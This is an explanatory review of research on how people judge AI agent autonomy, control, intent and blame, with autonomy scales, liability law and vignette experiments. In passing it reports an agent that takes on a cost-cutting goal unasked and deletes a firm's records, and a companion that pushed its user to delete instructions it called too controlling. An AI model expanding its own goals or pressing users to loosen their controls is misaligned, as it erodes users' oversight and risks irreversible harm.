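# How people judge the autonomy of AI agents: developer control, user control, intent and blame

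## What does it mean for an AI agent to be under more or less control?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running software or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. When an agent causes harm, people ask how far it acted on its own and how far somebody else controlled it. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers study those judgments because they affect who gets blamed. It is easy to confuse three things: how autonomous a system is, how autonomous it seems, and who deserves blame for what it did. An agent can seem far more autonomous than it is, and when a highly autonomous agent does damage, the company that built it may still be at fault.

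### Agents and the people around them

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that the leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on a model directing its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studies how people use agents, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used stricter criteria in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, change things in its environment, and handle vague instructions.

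The developer is the company or group that builds and trains the AI. The user is whoever gives the agent its task. There may also be a deployer between them, such as a business that offers another company's AI to its own customers. The EU's AI Act defines "deployer" differently. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act uses the term for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes, so a small firm that runs an agent in its office counts as one.

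### Who decides what

An AI agent is autonomous to the extent that it acts without control by others. The term need not imply free will. Staufer and colleagues use it to mean automation without a human in the loop, and explicitly exclude independent volition. An agent's autonomy depends on who sets its goal, who chooses the means, who approves each action, and who can stop it once it is running.

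A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. A twelve-person firm pays for about thirty online services. An AI agent with access to the firm's billing accounts cancels one that nobody has opened for months. That service held the firm's customer records, which the provider deletes when the subscription ends.

In the ask-first version, the owner tells the agent to cut the software bill, and the agent asks permission before each cancellation. The owner approves this one along with the rest. In the one-instruction version, the owner gives the same instruction and goes home, and the agent chooses what to cancel and cancels it overnight. In the self-set-goal version, the owner asks the agent only to file the month's invoices. The agent notices how much the firm spends and, without being asked, takes on the job of cutting the software bill.

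| Version | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the means? | Who approves each cancellation? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | Owner | Agent proposes, owner accepts or refuses | Owner | Owner, by refusing |
| One-instruction | Owner | Agent | Nobody | Owner, if watching |
| Self-set-goal | Agent | Agent | Nobody | Owner, on discovering that anything is happening |

The one-instruction version is closest to how people describe agents today. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that humans still supply most end goals, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, while the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Experiments nevertheless include agents that set their own goals. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote one story in which a human sets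 both the goal and the means, one in which the human sets the goal and the AI chooses the means, and one in which the AI chooses both.

Approving an agent's actions and stopping it should be treated as separate kinds of control because users trade one for the other. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the default setting makes the user approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so at least some of them were still watching even though they had given up checking every step in advance.

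### Control before use and control during use

A company exercises developer control in advance, through training, programming, built-in limits and testing. Users exercise control while the agent is working, through instructions, approvals, monitoring and interruption. In the software-bill story, the developer could have made the agent unable to cancel any service with stored data. The owner would then have kept the records in all three versions, however little they monitored the agent.

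These two kinds of control can vary independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do very little, but it works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools, and so can do far more, but keeps going back to its user for feedback.

Real products show the same separation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for what the agent can technically do, such as which files it may change, and another for when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes several ways of combining them, from full access without prompts to a bounded workspace that the agent may leave only with permission. The developer builds the boundary and chooses the defaults, but the user can change both settings, so they don't fully separate developer control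 from user control. *HERA* (2026) describes a laboratory agent for measurements on quantum devices. In its supervised mode, the agent writes each measurement step and a human operator runs it. In its other mode, the agent runs the steps itself, but any concern about the equipment returns it to the supervised mode until the operator grants autonomy again. The operator has more control in the supervised mode, though the agent never changes a safety limit in either.

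User control is only partly independent of developer control, because the developer decides which controls the user gets. Staufer and colleagues, working from public documentation up to the end of 2025, found a pause or stop mechanism for 20 of the 30 products they studied. They found none for four products that run autonomously. Users of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, could not easily step in once they had sent a request. If the owner in the example had bought an agent without a stop button, it would be odd to call the failure to stop it a lapse of user control.

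Responsibility for the limits can also be split between companies. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a platform on which other firms set up their own agents. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting where those agents will run, and that those firms cannot inspect the underlying model.

### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote operation undersea; the levels of driving automation are a familiar relative. Feng, McDonald and Zhang offer a scale for AI agents, which the TrustX framework adopts. They define autonomy more narrowly than above, as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and they grade it by the role that remains for the user. Their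 illustration is a request for a research report on generative AI in the United States. The model and the tools stay fixed while the user's role changes:

1. As an operator, the user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a page, and it takes no action until the user calls on it.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit whatever it produces, and can take over its part at any point.
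3. As a consultant, the user supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way of taking over directly.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. The user may list in advance the actions that need a signature.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other means of involvement.

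At the "approver" level, the second-highest in autonomy, the agent asks only in exceptional cases. The agent in the ask-first version must ask before every cancellation, so it has much less autonomy than that, despite what the level's name might suggest. The one-instruction version is at level four or five, depending on whether the agent would have consulted the owner about anything. The self-set-goal version does not fit naturally on the scale, because Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and nobody requested a smaller bill.

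Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas capability alone would have produced jumps. Anthropic attributes the growth partly to users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks.

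Feng, McDonald and Zhang define an agent's level of autonomy by how much user involvement its design calls for, but their proposed way of measuring it depends on the agent's capability. They propose running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement until it succeeds, and assigning a level based on how much help it needed. An agent that could finish the tasks alone would be assigned level five, even if its developer made it ask permission at every step.

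A single product can also occupy several levels. Staufer and colleagues place chat assistants mostly at levels one to three and browser agents at four and five, but they put ChatGPT's interface anywhere from one to four depending on the request, so a user may not foresee when a question will trigger real actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when human approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its configuration indicates. It recommends checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch faulty proposals that testers have planted.

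### Two meanings of "agency"

The word "agency" has more than one meaning in this literature. Carro and Lagnado use it almost interchangeably with "autonomy", because autonomy is the only component of agency that their stories vary. Their "high-agency" AI sets its own goal. In research on mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to others, agency is a mental capacity that covers planning and self-control, and psychologists contrast it with experience, the capacity to feel. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) review that work in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* and use the separate term "autonomy" for the capacity to self-govern.

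Other authors define agency and autonomy differently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so their example of a calculator agent with a single tool has low agency and high autonomy. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make up agency, including planning, learning and autonomy itself. A finding that people blame "high-agency" systems more could therefore be about who set the goal or about what sort of mind people saw in the machine, and readers can tell which only from the study's wording.

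### Causing harm, deserving blame and being liable

Causal responsibility is the extent to which a party brought about the outcome. Under the usual legal test, a party caused the harm if it would not have happened "but for" that party's contribution. Almost everyone in the software-bill story meets this test, because the records would still exist without the agent, the owner's decision to install it, the developer, or the provider's rule about deleting data. People still single out some of these causes as the ones that mattered, which Carro and Lagnado call the problem of cause selection.

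Blame is the judgment that someone is at fault. An owner who approved a cancellation because the agent had labelled the service "unused" helped to cause the loss but may deserve little blame for it. Blame often depends on foreseeability, which is whether a party could have predicted the outcome. The developer could foresee that some customer's agent would one day cancel something valuable, but not that this firm would lose these records. Blame also depends on intent, and it is possible to intend an action without intending its outcome. The agent cancelled the service on purpose, but nothing in the story suggests that it aimed to destroy the records.

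Legal liability is a separate matter, since a legislature can impose it regardless of autonomy or fault. The law firm Baker Botts explains that, since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If a customer in California sued the firm over the lost records, the firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but evidence that nobody could have foreseen the loss might help.

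The European Union has made liability less dependent on fault. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Covington (2025), another law firm, notes that the directive covers AI and other software. A developer could therefore owe compensation even if nobody thought it had behaved badly. The firm in the example could not claim, because according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, the right to compensation belongs to natural persons.

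### How the experiments work

Much of the evidence on how people make these judgments comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and then give ratings. Researchers prepare several versions of the story that differ only in chosen details. With the software-bill story, a researcher could randomly assign each participant one version and ask everyone to rate how much blame the agent, the owner and the developer deserve. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from whatever changed in the story. Ordinary surveys have more trouble identifying causes. *Employee cooperative behavior in organizations*, a vignette study of workplace training, gives the example of a survey that finds trained employees more cooperative. The training may have made them so, or cooperative people may get more training.

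Researchers can vary several details at once and test every combination. Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to feel), as both or as neither, which let them estimate the effect of each description separately. But the number of stories grows quickly as details are added. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making* shows that one detail with two settings and three details with four settings each already make 128 stories.

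Vignettes that vary only the agent's autonomy are hard to write. The ask-first and one-instruction versions above differ in who approves the cancellation, but also in what the owner knew beforehand. If participants blamed the owner more in the ask-first version, the reason could be either the owner's knowledge or the agent's lack of autonomy. Vignettes also leave out much of real life, since participants read only a paragraph or two about strangers and have no stake in the outcome.

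An effect size expresses how large a difference is relative to the spread of people's answers. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money and an AI that did so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's causal contribution at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. Each participant rated both parties, so the researchers took every person's difference between the two ratings and divided the average difference by the standard deviation of those differences:

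*d_z* = (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences) ≈ 38.2 / 49 ≈ 0.78

By convention, psychologists call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The formula matters when comparing studies. When different people rate the two things, researchers usually divide the gap by the spread of the ratings themselves, which gives about 1.3 for the same 38-point gap.

Mediation is a statistical pattern in which one factor appears to affect another through a third. Suppose participants who read the one-instruction version blame the agent more and also rate its actions as more intentional. Perceived intent might then be the mediator between autonomy and blame. The traditional analysis estimates how much the version of the story shifts perceived intent (*a*), then how strongly perceived intent is associated with blame among people who read the same version (*b*). The product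 *a* × *b* is the indirect effect, the part of the version's effect on blame that seems to occur through perceived intent.

Random assignment supports a causal claim only about the first of those links. The experimenter randomly assigned the stories but not participants' views of the agent's intent, so the link from intent to blame remains a correlation, as *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* stresses. Blame could even come first, if people who are already angry at the agent read intent into what it did. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* recommends a further experiment that directly manipulates the supposed middle step, here perceived intent. For the software-bill story, that would mean telling some participants that the agent had found the customer records before it cancelled the service, and telling others that it had not.

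## What makes people see an AI as acting on its own?

A researcher can make the agent in the software-bill story more autonomous by removing the owner's approval, or keep the facts the same and change only the wording. One group might read "the software cancelled the subscription" and another "the agent decided that the firm could do without the service". Either change might affect perceived autonomy, which is how autonomous the agent seems. The agent's behaviour, or a hint that it has feelings, might also affect it. Psychologists have studied all of these influences, though rarely together.

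### What people think the word means

Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. They first ran pilot studies of what Americans understand by autonomy and sentience, asking 124 people to define the words and another 100 to rank the capacities that go with each. The definitions of autonomy were about independence, freedom, decision-making and control. The capacities people associated with it included free will, self-control, changing one's own goals and making one's own choices.

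Engineers usually mean less by "autonomous" than many people in the pilots did. They may call an agent autonomous simply because no human approves its actions, while many people in the pilots had in mind something closer to a will. Participants also associated free will with sentience, emotions, self-awareness, human-like intelligence, pain and pleasure. Given this overlap, information about an AI's feelings probably affects how independent it seems.

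### An imaginary assistant

The main experiments were about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, each of 254 American adults read one of two descriptions, both with seven statements and a short anecdote about a cool breeze. The non-autonomous Corion "cannot turn themselves on ever" and "does not act independently from others in the world". When the breeze cooled the room, this Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and "acts completely independently from others in the world". When the breeze came, this Corion switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat.

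Participants then rated Corion from 0 to 100 on six capacities, such as controlling itself and deciding its own goals. The average was 74.7 for the autonomous Corion and 11.6 for the other. This gap is unsurprising, because people who have just read that an assistant acts completely independently will naturally say that it can decide its own goals. Pauketat and colleagues use the rating to check that the descriptions worked. The ratings of traits that the descriptions did not spell out are more interesting. The autonomous Corion scored about 28 points higher on mind perception, a scale that covers both thinking and feeling, and about 30 points higher on sentience.

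The anecdote itself may explain part of the rise in perceived sentience. One question was whether Corion could perceive with its senses, and an assistant that wakes up when the room cools has presumably sensed the change.

People who read about the autonomous Corion also gave slightly more moral consideration to AI in general. For example, they agreed more strongly that robots and AIs deserve respect. They also saw AI in general as slightly more harmful, but were no more in favor of banning advanced AI.

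Pauketat and colleagues did not measure blame for a harm. Every participant read about Corion's working day, in which a boss tells Corion that it is to blame for a mistake and must work overtime, but no question asked whether Corion deserved the blame. The "perceived harm" ratings measure the danger participants think AI in general poses to people, including future generations. These experiments are evidence about what makes an AI seem autonomous, but evidence linking autonomy to blame has to come from other studies.

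The two descriptions are also extreme. The autonomous Corion starts itself, picks its own goals and acts independently of everyone, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It resembles the agent in the self-set-goal version of the software-bill story. The other Corion is even more passive than the ask-first agent, which at least proposes cancellations. Most real agents fall between the two, and we can't infer much from the 63-point gap about how differently people would rate two such agents.

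### Feelings as evidence of independence

In Experiment 2, Pauketat and colleagues described Corion to 256 new participants as either sentient or not. The sentient Corion "has unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods. A cool breeze gave it intense pleasure, and it stayed content for a long time. Although the description was about sensing, processing information and feeling, participants rated this Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy than the version without sentience.

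The table below gives the effect sizes from both experiments.

| Rating | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous (Experiment 1) | Effect of describing Corion as sentient (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy of Corion | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Perceived sentience of Corion | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Mind perception of Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Acceptable treatment of AI in general | 0.44 | 0.24 (not statistically significant) |
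| Fairness applies to AI in general | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Perceived harm from AI in general | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not statistically significant) | 0.30 |

Describing an AI as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by 1.64, while describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by 1.30. These figures come from separate experiments, so Pauketat and colleagues then tested the two descriptions together. In Experiment 3, 741 people read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 people, without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in case the words themselves had triggered associations.

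The asymmetry remained, but the spillover was much weaker. The percentages here are partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in a rating that one factor explains after setting aside the other factor. In Experiment 3, the autonomy description explained 73% of the variation in perceived autonomy, and the sentience description explained 5%. The autonomy description explained 2% of the variation in perceived sentience. In Experiment 4, the figures were 62%, 4% and 2%, in the same order.

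The difference probably arose because participants in Experiment 2 weren't told whether the sentient Corion could act independently, and they assumed that a thing with feelings could. In the crossed experiments, everyone had explicit information about independence, so they had less to assume. Pauketat and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that people who think of an AI as sentient also tend to think of it as autonomous. Outside the laboratory, people rarely get a list of seven statements about what an agent can do, so the larger effect in Experiment 2 may be the better guide to everyday impressions.

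Ratings of harm also fit this account. Describing Corion as autonomous made AI in general seem slightly more harmful in every experiment that tested this, whereas describing it as sentient did so only in Experiment 2, where participants could also assume it was autonomous. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) reports a related effect. Presenting AI as more autonomous and less interdependent increased belief in conspiracy theories about it, such as the theory that authorities will use AI to oppress humanity. Perceived threat to society mediated the effect in most cases. The experiments included participants from the United States and China.

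### Renaming a machine

The Corion descriptions include claims about what the assistant can do, so it is reasonable for a participant to call it autonomous. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) gave participants almost none of that information. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. In one, a metal rod impales the shoulder of a worker who is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was. The two versions were otherwise identical, and neither included anything about what the machine had chosen to do or why. Each person read about eight different accidents, four with each kind of label.

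In Study 1, with 145 participants, the "autonomous robot" label raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. In Study 2, with 143 participants, the increases were 0.30 and 0.35 points. These effects are statistically reliable but small. The average would rise by 0.3 if three in ten people moved their answer up by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. Dawtry and Callan suggest that people blamed the robots more because they saw more agency in them.

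Agency here means a mental capacity, as in research on mind perception, but the questions measured it fairly loosely. One was whether the machine could exert self-control, and another was whether it could influence the outcome of situations, which a machine without a mind, such as an industrial loom, can also do. The blame score averaged agreement that the machine was blameworthy and morally responsible with agreement that it "caused this accident to happen", so some of the 0.3 points may reflect causal responsibility rather than blame. "Autonomous" and "robot" always appeared together in the label, so either word could account for most of the effect.

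Study 2 also measured how capable of feeling people thought the robots and machines were. Both scored close to zero, and the label made no difference. With Corion, by contrast, information about autonomy raised perceived sentience by about 30 points. A story about an assistant that develops an interest in the wind can evidently suggest an inner life in a way that a two-word label doesn't.

In Study 1, participants also judged a human manager who was directly responsible for employees' health and safety. They blamed the manager about equally in the two conditions (a difference of 0.03 points), even though they blamed the robot more in one of them.

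Dawtry and Callan's Study 3 varied the machine's abilities instead of its name. The 282 participants read about ABTAC, an armed humanoid robot for military use. The more sophisticated version had "state of the art" sensors that gave it a detailed and accurate picture of its surroundings, while the less sophisticated one monitored its surroundings with cameras, microphones and motion sensors. The descriptions also differed in navigation, target tracking and the level of human oversight. After rating the robot's agency, participants read about a team's raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer ordered a technical operator to deploy ABTAC, which fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances. The team found two dead men and an injured civilian girl, who later died.

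| Rating (seven-point scale) | Less sophisticated ABTAC | More sophisticated ABTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's agency | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Blame for the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame for the officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Blame for the operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Participants rated the more sophisticated robot more than a point higher on agency and about half a point higher on blame. They blamed the operator slightly less, but that difference could easily be chance. The two robots also differed in how much humans controlled them, which complicates the result. If participants had been paying close attention to control, they might also have judged the officer and the operator differently, and they didn't. They still blamed both humans much more than the robot.

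### Tool or artist?

People in the art world have financial reasons to describe an AI as independent. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500, against an initial estimate of $10,000. Christie's told the public that the picture was "not the product of a human mind", although Obvious, a Parisian art collective, had selected, printed and marketed it. The collective had apparently used code lightly adapted from work that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had put online.

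In the first of two studies in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read an account of how people and an AI produced an artwork, then answered questions about how human-like the AI was. Their answers varied widely, even though they had all read the same account. Those above the median on human-likeness gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 for those below it. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that seeing the AI as human-like caused people to hold it more responsible.

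In the second study, one group read a description of an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and the other read about an AI artist that took actions itself. Participants who read the second description saw the AI as more human-like and held it more responsible for the work, whether the outcome was a prestigious sale or a fine for breaking copyright law. They also held the human artist less responsible, and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. Judging from the published test statistics, these effects were roughly 0.3 to 0.4, between small and medium. When participants divided the sale money or the fine, those who read the second description again assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist.

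Dawtry and Callan found no change in blame for the manager, but Epstein and colleagues found that the human artist's responsibility fell. A difference in what the two studies changed may explain this. The manager's job was the same whichever label the machine had. In the art study, a human artist operated the AI in the "tool" version, while the AI acted independently in the "agent" version, so readers could reasonably conclude that the artist had done less in the second. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that they varied agent-like behaviour and human-like language together, so their result cannot be put down to wording alone.

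### Disobedience, persistence and distance

A machine's behavior can also make it look independent. Harbers, Peeters and Neerincx (2017), in *Perceived Autonomy of Robots*, asked firefighters to rate search-and-rescue robots in various shapes and situations. Disobedience, more complex tasks and greater physical distance from the operator could all increase perceived autonomy. Disobedience is a good clue to autonomy because a robot that ignores orders is escaping somebody's control, but distance is a poor one because an operator may have complete control of a robot on the far side of a building.

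People also infer autonomy from how an AI talks. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot that followed hidden conversational strategies. Sometimes Day kept pressing on a subject, and at other times it said it was bored and changed the subject. Participants took the persistence as a sign of intention and the changes of subject as deliberate attempts to take over. One said that Day had "a mind of its own". But Day had very little autonomy by the standards of the software-bill story, because it could only talk, its designers had chosen its goals, and the participant could leave at any time.

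At the end, Yun and colleagues showed participants the goals they had programmed into Day. Some felt empowered and others were disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which discusses the same study, adds that 11 of the 22 had said that Day had its own agenda. After the reveal, all of them reinterpreted what had happened, but they kept using phrases such as "Day wanted depth". For some participants, this was probably more than a figure of speech, unlike saying that a car doesn't want to start. Participants had also felt guilty after trolling Day and relieved when it set boundaries, even though they knew it was artificial.

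Telling people whether a robot is acting on its own does not always have much effect on how they respond to it. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues invited 33 people to look after an absent friend's cat with the help of a Pepper robot. An operator controlled the robot remotely in every session. The experimenters told 16 participants that the robot was acting independently, and told the other 17 about the operator and showed them the control room. The two groups were about equally willing to follow the robot's requests, which included showing it an identity document. The first group rated the robot as more sincere, but ratings of its reliability, capability and ethics did not differ significantly. With so few participants and so many comparisons, the one difference could be due to chance, and the study could easily have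 missed others. The design is still useful because only the participants' beliefs about who controlled the robot differed between the groups.

### People who built the agent themselves

Knowing exactly how an agent works might lead someone to see it as a mechanism. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. (This is not the Feng who proposed the five roles for users.) The companions had features originally built for agents, such as long-term memory, tools, and timers that activate the model when the user is away.

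One participant had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. Later, after a scheduled wake-up, her AI companion searched the school's website, and she was moved that it had remembered. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the behaviour, she said it did not, because the program had only woken him, and what to do next was "something he decided at that moment". Another participant valued her companion's independent personality while accepting that it might be simulated. A third said she knew AI had no consciousness but experienced hers as more like a being with a soul.

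The woman with the timer was partly right. She had decided when the agent would run and what tools it had, but the model selected the search without any instruction from her. In the terms of the software-bill story, the agent had set a small goal and chosen the means. Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the configuration leaves a choice open. This does not show whether the model wanted anything, and the choice still depended on the developer's training and on what the user had told the agent before. But she made a finer distinction than people do when they judge an agent by its label.

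The experience led some participants to give up some control over their companions. One deleted much of her written instructions at the "strong suggestion" of her companion, which had called them too controlling. Another created a file for their companion's wishes. But participants still set limits. One required confirmation before any spending, and another restricted her companion to reading files after it altered some on her computer and broke its own messaging connection.

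The researchers recruited all ten participants through one social media platform. All were women, and nine described their companions as romantic partners. These ten cases show that a person can understand the technology and still have a strong sense of the agent's independence, but they don't show how common this is. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) describes the same tension among users more generally. Users frequently spoke of an AI as having an independent consciousness, and many also acknowledged that it was a data-driven program.

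On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posts in which agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness attracted wide attention from observers who didn't know how the agents worked. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which used the timing of posts to separate autonomous activity from human intervention, traces those posts to agents with clear signs of human involvement. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people write the configuration files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some give their agents more latitude than others. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) quotes one user's agent describing its situation as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". The woman with the timer saw her companion in a similar way. However, the agent's statement is weak evidence of its actual autonomy, because the user had also configured how it would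 describe their relationship.

### What a rating of perceived autonomy measures

A study might find that people blame an AI agent more when they rate it as more autonomous. Those ratings may reflect the fact that nobody approved the agent's actions, but they may also reflect the word "autonomous", the agent's persistent manner or an apology that sounded heartfelt. Only the lack of approval bears directly on who could have prevented the harm. A developer can alter the other cues to make an agent look more or less independent without changing what it can do.

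Users cannot see some of the features that matter for control. Feng and colleagues also inspected the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, without running them, and compared how each one decides whether to send an unrequested message. Miru, a companion app, checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers a message. GAIA, an assistant, has a written instruction for the model to stop without notifying the user if it was triggered by mistake, but no code enforces that instruction. An add-on for companions, dylan-heartbeat, sends whatever the model produces unless the output includes an explicit marker for no action. An unwanted message could come from a gap in the developer's checks, a model that failed to follow its instructions, or software working as designed. The user would see the same message in each case and might conclude that the agent wanted to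 talk.

Perceived autonomy can also be hard to separate from other impressions. In Experiment 2 of the Corion research, ratings of autonomy and sentience had a correlation of 0.78, so measuring only one would have captured much of the other. Yet when Pauketat and colleagues statistically analysed the individual questions, they found that autonomy and sentience were distinguishable dimensions. People can tell the two apart, at least when the questions and descriptions make the difference clear.

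Researchers could deal with much of this by asking about control separately. In the software-bill story, they could ask "Did the agent seem to have a mind of its own?", which is a matter of impression, and also "Could the owner have refused this cancellation?", which has a correct answer. Asking both would show whether participants who blame the agent had understood who was in control. Researchers could also vary only whether the owner clicked "approve", keeping the agent's name, tone and actions identical. They could then keep the approval fixed and change "software" to "autonomous agent".

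## Why would autonomy lead to blame, and where does intent come in?

Dawtry and Callan's participants blamed an "autonomous robot" slightly more than a "machine" that did the same damage. Acting without anyone's control doesn't seem enough to explain this, since storms do too and nobody blames a storm for a broken roof. The usual explanation is that an agent acting on its own seems to act on purpose, and that people blame those who do harm on purpose. Researchers have mostly tested the link from autonomy to perceived intent and the link from perceived intent to blame in separate studies.

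### The path model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out a detailed account of how people arrive at blame, known as the path model. It begins when somebody notices a harm or a broken rule. The observer then considers a series of questions:

1. Cause: did an agent, meaning anyone or anything capable of acting, bring this about? If not, there is nobody to blame.
2. Intent: did the agent do it on purpose?
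3. Reasons, if the agent did it on purpose: was there a good justification? With one, the agent gets little blame. Without one, it gets the most.
4. Obligation and capacity, if the agent did not do it on purpose: should the agent have prevented the harm, and could it have done so?

Intent therefore not only adds to blame but also determines what observers consider next. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) describe the paths for intentional and unintentional acts as "very different tracks". Suppose a bus passenger treads on a stranger's foot. If he did it on purpose, observers want to know why, and they will forgive him if he was pushing the stranger clear of a falling suitcase. If it was an accident, they consider whether he should have been looking where he was going and whether he could have kept his balance when the bus braked.

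The path model describes how people reach a judgment, and people can follow every step and still reach a judgment that is indefensible. Niemi and Young (2014) use it to show how someone might come to blame a rape victim. The observer sees the victim as a cause of the attack, accepts that she did not intend it, decides that she had an obligation to prevent it, and concludes that she could have. This follows the model's steps in order, but the victim had no such obligation. People could make a similar mistake about an AI agent by assuming it has a duty or an ability that it lacks.

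### The software bill, step by step

Here is how the path model might apply to the loss of the customer records in the one-instruction version of the software-bill story:

| Question | Agent | Owner | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped to cause the loss? | Yes, by cancelling | Yes, by giving the instruction | Yes, by building an agent that could cancel |
| Intended the loss? | Nothing suggests it | No | No |
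| Had an obligation to prevent it? | Depends on what people think its job includes | Yes, the firm was responsible for the records | Probably, through limits or warnings |
| Could have prevented it? | Only if it could find out what the service held | Yes, by checking or by requiring approval | Yes, by blocking cancellations that delete data |

Nobody intended the loss, so blame for it depends on each party's obligation and capacity to prevent it. In the ask-first version, the owner could have refused this particular cancellation, so their capacity to prevent the loss is more obvious. The agent is easier to defend, because asking permission may be all that people expect of it.

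In the version where the agent sets its own goal, observers could blame it for intentionally taking on the job of cutting costs, as well as for unintentionally losing the records. Because it took on the job on purpose, they would consider its reasons. Some might excuse it because it was trying to save the firm money, while others would think it should not have tried.

This makes the question "Did the agent act intentionally?" ambiguous in experiments, because one participant may be thinking of the cancellation and another of the lost records. Greater autonomy could easily raise the average answer even if no participant believed that the agent wanted the records gone.

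### Three kinds of control

The psychologist Mark Alicke proposed a different account in 2000, the culpable control model. He argued that people assess three kinds of control when they decide how much to blame someone:

- Control over the behaviour: did the person act deliberately and freely?
- Control over the causal chain: did the act produce the harm, or did other causes contribute?
- Control over the outcome: did the person want or foresee the harm?

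The agent in the one-instruction version had a lot of control over its behaviour, because it chose which services to cancel. It had less control over the causal chain, since the records disappeared only because of the provider's deletion rule. It had little control over the outcome if it did not know what the service held.

An agent that no longer needs its owner's approval has more control over its behaviour, but it is no better at foreseeing what will happen. Someone who concludes that an unsupervised agent must have meant to destroy the records is confusing control over behaviour with control over the outcome.

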